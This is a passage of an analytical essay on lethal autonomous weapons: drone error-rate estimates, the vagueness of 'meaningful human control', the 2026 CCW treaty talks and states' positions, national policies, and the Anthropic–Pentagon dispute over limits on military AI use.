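- Each civilian vehicle counts as one encounter. If each of the five drones separately inspects all 40 vehicles, n is 200 and the bound rises to 4.
- The tests give the right false-alarm rate for this place. If ten of the 40 vehicles are armoured tractors that the drones mistake 30 per cent of the time, the bound is 3.6.
- The traffic estimate is right. If an evacuation brings 400 civilian vehicles into the square, n × f is 8, and only the cap of five holds the bound down.
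- Misidentification is the only source of wrongful strikes. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently hit a wall because of a steering mistake, and the formula also leaves out tanks whose crews are surrendering.

Better tests would help most with the false-alarm rate. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate argued during the talks that tests must reflect how unpredictable real combat is.

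The average holds even if the drones' errors are not independent, but it doesn't show how bad one mission could be. If all five drones fail to recognize ambulances in the same conditions, most missions may harm no ambulances while one may destroy five. The formula also counts strikes rather than deaths, so a strike on a full bus counts the same as a strike on a car carrying only its driver.

The cap on strikes depends less than any other limit on knowing the place or the image model. Five one-way drones can explode only five times, even if they misidentify every vehicle they see. This is a good argument for restoring the reference to the number of engagements, as Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC all wanted. Norway noted that a weapon could be required to get new authorisation after a set number of attacks. That requirement would matter more for a sentry gun with a thousand rounds, or a swarm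 of several hundred drones, than for the commander's five.

### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

A rule that requires "meaningful" or "context-appropriate" control may forbid nothing that a government wants to do. Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that there was broad support for meaningful human control but no agreement on what it requires. Russia, for example, told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that states should decide its forms and methods. If each state also judges whether its own methods are good enough, the rule will constrain very little.

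Defenders of the standard can reply that the law of war already relies on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible". Crootof sees some benefit in imprecision when technology changes quickly, as long as existing humanitarian protections limit how states interpret the standard. A fixed 40-minute limit might be needlessly strict for a weapon that hunts submarines in an empty ocean and far too generous for one that hunts vehicles in a town.

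Other areas of law manage with standards this vague. Drivers must take reasonable care, and courts have worked out what that means through many cases. Vagueness is a more serious problem for weapons, because courts hear few cases about military targeting and the army that carried out the attack often holds most of the evidence.

More precise terms would help, even without a numerical threshold. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, breaks effective control into understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, effective ways to intervene and attribution of responsibility. It discusses lost data links and swarms separately. At the UN talks, a delegate from Nottingham University proposed defining reliability as the probability that a weapon and its anticipated effects will be correct, which testers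 can at least estimate. But Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the experts repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" without agreeing on it, and that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term.

Governments could also make the standard easier to enforce by requiring commanders to record their assumptions before a launch. The record would list the area, the flight time, the maximum number of strikes, the expected civilian traffic, the tested false-alarm rate and the test conditions. An investigator could then check whether anyone had looked at the traffic or tested the drones near farms. An army that had done no tests would have to leave the test entries blank, so it would benefit less than it does now from not knowing how its weapons behave.

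Even with such a record, reasonable officers could disagree about whether an expected 0.8 wrongful strikes is too many for a chance to stop a column of tanks. The answer would depend partly on who was likely to be in the vehicles. But an investigator does not need an exact threshold to conclude that a commander lacks meaningful control if she sends drones over a town for four hours with no idea of their false-alarm rate and no way to recall them.

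## Who sets the rules: treaty talks, governments and AI companies

A government could order its own commanders to keep records like these, but it might hesitate if its enemies did not have to do the same, which is one reason to want a treaty. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva for a review conference, which they hold about every five years, and had to decide whether to start negotiating one. On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The experts are due to meet in March and August 2027.

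### How the word "negotiate" disappeared

The CCW makes law through protocols, each of which sets rules for one category of weapon. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of talks in 2027 to produce a new protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). They did not say which weapons it should ban. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the question, then suggested a slower timetable of fifteen days a year in 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

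A dispute over observer rights disrupted the first day of the conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The day before, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers, including the European Union, speak. Russia had raised the same objection in 2023. That year the parties ended up holding their whole annual meeting informally and settling its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

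*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. It comes from the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. In its account, the proposal shrank as follows.

| When | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft ready by 2028 |
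| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
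| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Deciding by consensus favours whichever government can best live with no agreement. The experts' old mandate had ended with their September report, so if the conference had failed, the CCW would have had no talks on these weapons at all. Supporters of a treaty badly wanted to avoid that, while Russia apparently did not mind. As the night went on, the supporters had to choose between a weaker text and none, and each time they chose the weaker text. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This strengthened Russia's bargaining position, because there is little point in trying to persuade someone who has no authority to agree.

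A voting rule would probably have produced a different result. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them were parties to the convention, they had well over the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

There is a serious argument for consensus, though. It keeps the governments with the largest arsenals in the talks, and a rule that Russia and the United States had accepted would matter more than one they had ignored. But they rarely accept one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*, repeats the claim that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. This is slightly unfair, since the parties adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded shells and bombs after a war. But that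 protocol does not restrict the use of any weapon, and the last ones that did date from 1995 and 1996.

### What the new mandate adds

The experts' previous mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (reprinted in UN, 2025). Their new mandate is to elaborate the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the result but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

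The pessimistic view of the treaty talks seems closer to the truth. Governments have moved from listing the parts of a text to writing one, and they have a date to finish it. But any of the 128 parties can block the text while the experts are writing it, or later refuse to adopt it as a protocol. Supporters gave up the word "prohibitions" to get this far, and to restore it they would have to persuade the same opponents, any of whom could still block the text.

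### Why many states want a binding treaty

Estimates of support for a treaty vary with what people count. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots said that 130 countries favoured a binding instrument, a figure that must include some countries outside the CCW. Fewer had said they were ready to begin negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Supporting a treaty in a speech commits a government to very little, so the smaller number is probably the better guide to what governments would do.

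Supporters of a treaty mainly argue that armies already use these weapons, and that what armies do will become the norm if there is no law. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. In a video message to the conference, he asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

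Supporters could get much of this from a non-binding text if governments followed it. The argument for a treaty is that governments are least likely to follow guidelines when the stakes are highest. Suppose two armies have both promised to keep flights like that of the five drones under an hour. One of them is losing, and longer flights would help. If a treaty sets the limit, the army's lawyers can tell the general that breaking it is illegal, other governments can demand an explanation, and the country's parliament may have made it a crime. The general can more easily dismiss a list of good practices by saying that circumstances have changed. Governments also abandon treaties under this kind of pressure, as some have done with the landmine ban, but they at least have to announce it publicly and give some months' notice.

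### The American proposal

The United States proposed that the experts work for five more years on a non-binding instrument. American officials gave their reasons in a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). They argued that the law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that governments can adopt and revise non-binding rules faster as technology changes. They also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the countries that ratified it.

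The point about revision is good. A treaty written in 2012, when Human Rights Watch expected fully autonomous weapons to be decades away, might have contained definitions that nobody could apply to a learned image model. But speed is a weak argument for a plan that takes five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told *The Guardian* that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Every arms treaty, including several that the United States has joined, also creates separate regimes.

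American officials also claim that states' experience "demonstrates" that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the risk to civilians. It may well do so in some cases, since a missile that can recognise its target in the last seconds is less likely to hit a neighbouring house. But showing this in general would take the same kind of test that Arkin's and Müller's predictions need, and a government that had run such a test could greatly strengthen its case by releasing the results.

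Accounts differ on how much the United States did to block the treaty. Løvold blames both Washington and Moscow, and concludes that both got what they sought. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had been filibustering in bad faith while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts could be right, since a government that dislikes a proposal need not obstruct it if another already is. The Americans did not get everything they asked for. The mandate runs for two years, not five, and does not require the instrument to be non-binding.

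### Russia's objections

Russia has argued for years that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Its delegation in Geneva reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which is consistent with that view.

The argument that existing law is enough is respectable, and some Western lawyers accept it, but it would be more convincing from a government that applied the law strictly. If existing rules are enough, they presumably cover sending drones that nobody can recall to look for propane tanks in a city, yet Russia has shown no sign of prosecuting whoever launched such drones at Zaporizhzhia. The dispute over observers is harder to explain as a legal objection. Keeping the European Union silent does not show that the law is complete, but it used up time in a five-day conference.

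### China's narrow definition

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, China abstained when the General Assembly's committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, but in Geneva it expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. China has spoken in favour of a ban since 2018, but that ban would cover few weapons.

In a position paper that year, Chinese diplomats listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned them:

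- the weapon carries enough force to kill;
- people neither intervene in its task nor control it at any point from beginning to end;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

A later Chinese paper from 2022 used much the same list to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which states would only regulate. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the commander's drones are acceptable. They can kill and nobody can recall them, but they attack only what their image model classifies as an armoured vehicle, and their makers froze that model before delivery. Under that reading, the drones would still be acceptable if they targeted men carrying rifles.

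This definition would forbid few, if any, weapons that an army would want. A machine that kills regardless of the target is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, and the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. In 2018 China also said it wanted to ban the use of such weapons, not their development. A protocol on these lines would let China appear more willing than the United States to accept limits while giving up almost nothing.

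A weak first ban might still be worth accepting to include China from the start. Arms treaties have often begun with a small prohibition that nearly everyone could accept, and parties have widened some of them later, as they did when they tightened the CCW's landmine rules in 1996. But governments might then cite the ban as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

### Where the European states stand

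Bot Mutiny's summary of *The Guardian* gives conflicting accounts of where Britain, France and Germany stood. It describes European and NATO states as willing to have a new protocol, but lists all three among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

Their earlier papers explain some of this. In 2022 France and Germany joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing a "two-tier" approach, in which states would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. That year Britain signed another paper with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which offered principles and good practices under existing law but no new prohibitions. A preference for a non-binding text therefore fits Britain's record well and the French and German records less well.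 But the two-tier paper did not commit France or Germany to a treaty, and a government may be willing to discuss a protocol while hoping for something weaker.

A government's praise for the talks is weak evidence that it wants a treaty. The United Kingdom (2025) called the experts' discussions "constructive and detailed" and gave much of the credit to the chair's draft text, but a government can find a draft useful either as a treaty to sign or as guidance to cite. Without a full public record of the closed sessions, where delegates argued over the mandate, it seems best to count Britain as sceptical about a treaty and to treat the positions of France and Germany as undecided.

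### The vote in the General Assembly

On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the conference, 163 countries in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number as Løvold.

Support has been high but has not grown much. The committee's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the states against. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a resolution in the full Assembly, according to the UN. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, again with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).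 The United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, was among the five against. The full Assembly then adopted the text by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Totals in the full Assembly tend to be a little higher because more delegations attend.

None of these resolutions requires anyone to change a weapon. They matter because the Assembly decides by vote, so Russia cannot stop it from starting negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Governments can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate. Løvold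 thinks that states serious about the problem must now go elsewhere.

A treaty made in this way could be stronger, since the states writing it would not have to satisfy those most opposed to it, but it would bind only the states that joined. The Assembly launched the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has signed it. If the same happened with this treaty, the ban would cover Ireland and New Zealand but not the armies most likely to send out drones like the commander's.

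The landmine treaty suggests that such a ban can have some effect on countries that don't join. The United States never joined it, but used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Several things contributed to this, including the kind of wars it fought, but American officials also had to explain to allies why they kept a weapon those allies had given up. The effect was weaker when a large war came. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had itself joined the treaty.

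The 163 votes are also a poor predictor of how many states would join a treaty. A government can vote for a resolution that expresses concern and calls for more talks without accepting a ban. India voted against the 2023 resolution and China abstained, so some of the states with the largest armies were unwilling to support even that.

### National law and doctrine

Governments can limit their own armies without a treaty. In the United States, most of the limits come from the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which a defense secretary can rewrite. Congress has mostly required the department to keep it informed. The defense act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved or deployed.

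In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would go further. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. The bill has poor prospects because Slotkin is in the minority party, but moving the rule into a statute is important because a later defence secretary could not then revoke it alone.

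The bill's effect would depend on what counts as authorising a killing. When the commander launches the five drones, she authorises them to strike whatever matches the profile. If that is enough, the bill would change little, because a person normally launches even an autonomous weapon. If a person must authorise each strike, the bill would forbid the drones, and it might also forbid defences that fire at crewed aircraft faster than a sailor can approve each shot.

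Other governments have made firm promises that depend on a similar detail. French ministers have said since at least 2019 that France will not entrust the decision over life and death to a machine acting with full autonomy. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and act without any human command. But it accepted "partially autonomous" ones, which a commander may assign to identify, classify and attack targets within set limits of time, space and purpose. The five drones look much more like partially autonomous weapons, so a French minister could send them out and still truthfully repeat the promise.

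A British doctrine publication from 2017 set an even stricter test, describing an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon could do this, so ministers could promise never to use such a system without giving up any existing weapon. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition did not match those used by other countries. Since 2022 British policy has instead required "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a weapon's life. This is an improvement because it applies to weapons that exist, though it leaves the Ministry of Defence to judge what each context requires.

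These policies give officers some guidance, and the French committee's limits on time and space are sensible. But each policy rules out a type of machine that hardly anyone is building and permits the drones that armies want.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also set rules by refusing to sell their systems for certain uses. In early 2026, this led to an open conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

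In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited some uses of its model, Claude. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. The Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on what that meant for Claude, and Hegseth gave the company until the evening of Friday 27 February to drop its restrictions.

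Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which have no person in the loop. He described partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine as vital to defending democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove necessary too. But he objected that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that the proper oversight does not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable.

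The company's position was closer to Müller's than to that of the campaigners who want a ban. It was based on evidence about how often the machine errs, not on the dignity of the person killed, and would lapse if the evidence became good enough.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, or for illegal surveillance. It objected that a company should not be able to dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. Neither side said it wanted such weapons, but officials were thinking about who would decide in a case that nobody had foreseen, and they did not want to have to call a supplier during a war.

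When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The law behind such labels is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, and neither concerned whether the Pentagon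 has to accept a supplier's limits, which it does not, since it can buy from someone else.

Most of the military's use of Claude was not in dispute. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used it in the attack on Iran that began on 28 February, including to assess intelligence and identify targets. Anthropic's two exceptions allowed this as long as a person approved each strike, so they would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab that day.

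### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it published part of the contract the next day. The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That clause forbids only what other rules already forbid. Directive 3000.09 lets commanders exercise their judgement before launch, so the clause alone would probably not keep an OpenAI model out of an approved autonomous weapon. OpenAI pointed to other protections. It would supply the models only through the cloud, which a weapon that has to work without a radio link cannot depend on. It would also keep control of its safety software and have some of its staff involved. OpenAI said the contract refers to the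 rules as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not change what the contract allows.

The restriction to the cloud is the most useful of these, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "appropriate". It would keep the model out of the five drones, but it wouldn't prevent a planning system at headquarters from using the model to choose targets for them while they still had a link.

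Google once had the strictest rule on weapons among the large AI companies. In 2018 it promised not to design AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the forerunner of the system used in Iran. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included a statement that the models were not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If the report is accurate, Google gave up the power to enforce that limit.

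### Should a supplier limit what a government may delegate?

The Pentagon's argument starts from democracy. Voters chose the president, and Congress can investigate the defense secretary and cut the budget, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful uses of force are acceptable, its executives hold some military power and answer for it only to shareholders and customers. Executives who have never seen a battle might also have worse judgement than the army, and could forbid a weapon that would have spared civilians.

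An army that has built its planning around one company's model also faces a practical risk, because it cannot replace the model quickly. Makers of rifles and aircraft do not reserve the right to approve each mission, but if an AI supplier could switch off its model, or if the model refused a request during an operation, soldiers might die because of a disagreement about contract terms.

These are strong reasons against letting a company intervene in an operation already under way, but much weaker reasons against letting it publicly refuse, in advance, to sell its product for a stated purpose. The Pentagon then knows what it is buying and can go to a competitor. A free country ordinarily lets people refuse to make weapons, so it can hardly require a company that makes some kinds to make all of them.

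Another reason to let a manufacturer refuse to sell its product is that it knows how the product fails. Suppose a company knows that its model gets one case in twenty wrong and believes this is too many for a weapon that nobody can call back. It could sell the model with a warning and let the army decide. That respects the army's authority, but in an urgent case the warning may go unread, and a refusal is harder to overlook.

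"Any lawful use" also means less than it appears to when the law is unsettled. The Pentagon's lawyers would usually decide what was lawful, and the governments in Geneva have just declined to say more clearly what the law requires. A company that accepts the phrase is mostly agreeing to trust its customer. This may be reasonable with a government that publishes its directives and faces independent courts, but it would be a terrible general principle. If a Russian programmer had refused to train a drone to look for propane tanks beside a petrol station, few people would object that programmers should not restrict their government.

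I think a supplier is therefore entitled to set limits on what it sells, provided it sets them beforehand, and a government is entitled to buy elsewhere. But I don't think the government is entitled to punish the refusal with a label meant for saboteurs, because that discourages other companies from saying that their products are not good enough, which the army needs to hear more than most customers do.

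A company's right to refuse does not make its refusal effective. OpenAI reached its agreement on the same day that Anthropic lost its contract. A company is in much the same position as the conscript in the gun crew. Its refusal would have more effect if its model were far better than rival models, or if all the leading companies refused the same thing, but the objection about unelected power would then also be stronger.

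A drone like the commander's can be built without any of these companies. Its image model is small enough to run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars, and a modest team could train one with software that anyone can download. The large companies' limits matter more for systems that plan, sort intelligence or coordinate many weapons at once, where the most capable models have an advantage. For the drones, only a legislature or a treaty can set rules that bind both the officers who launch them and the many small firms that build them.
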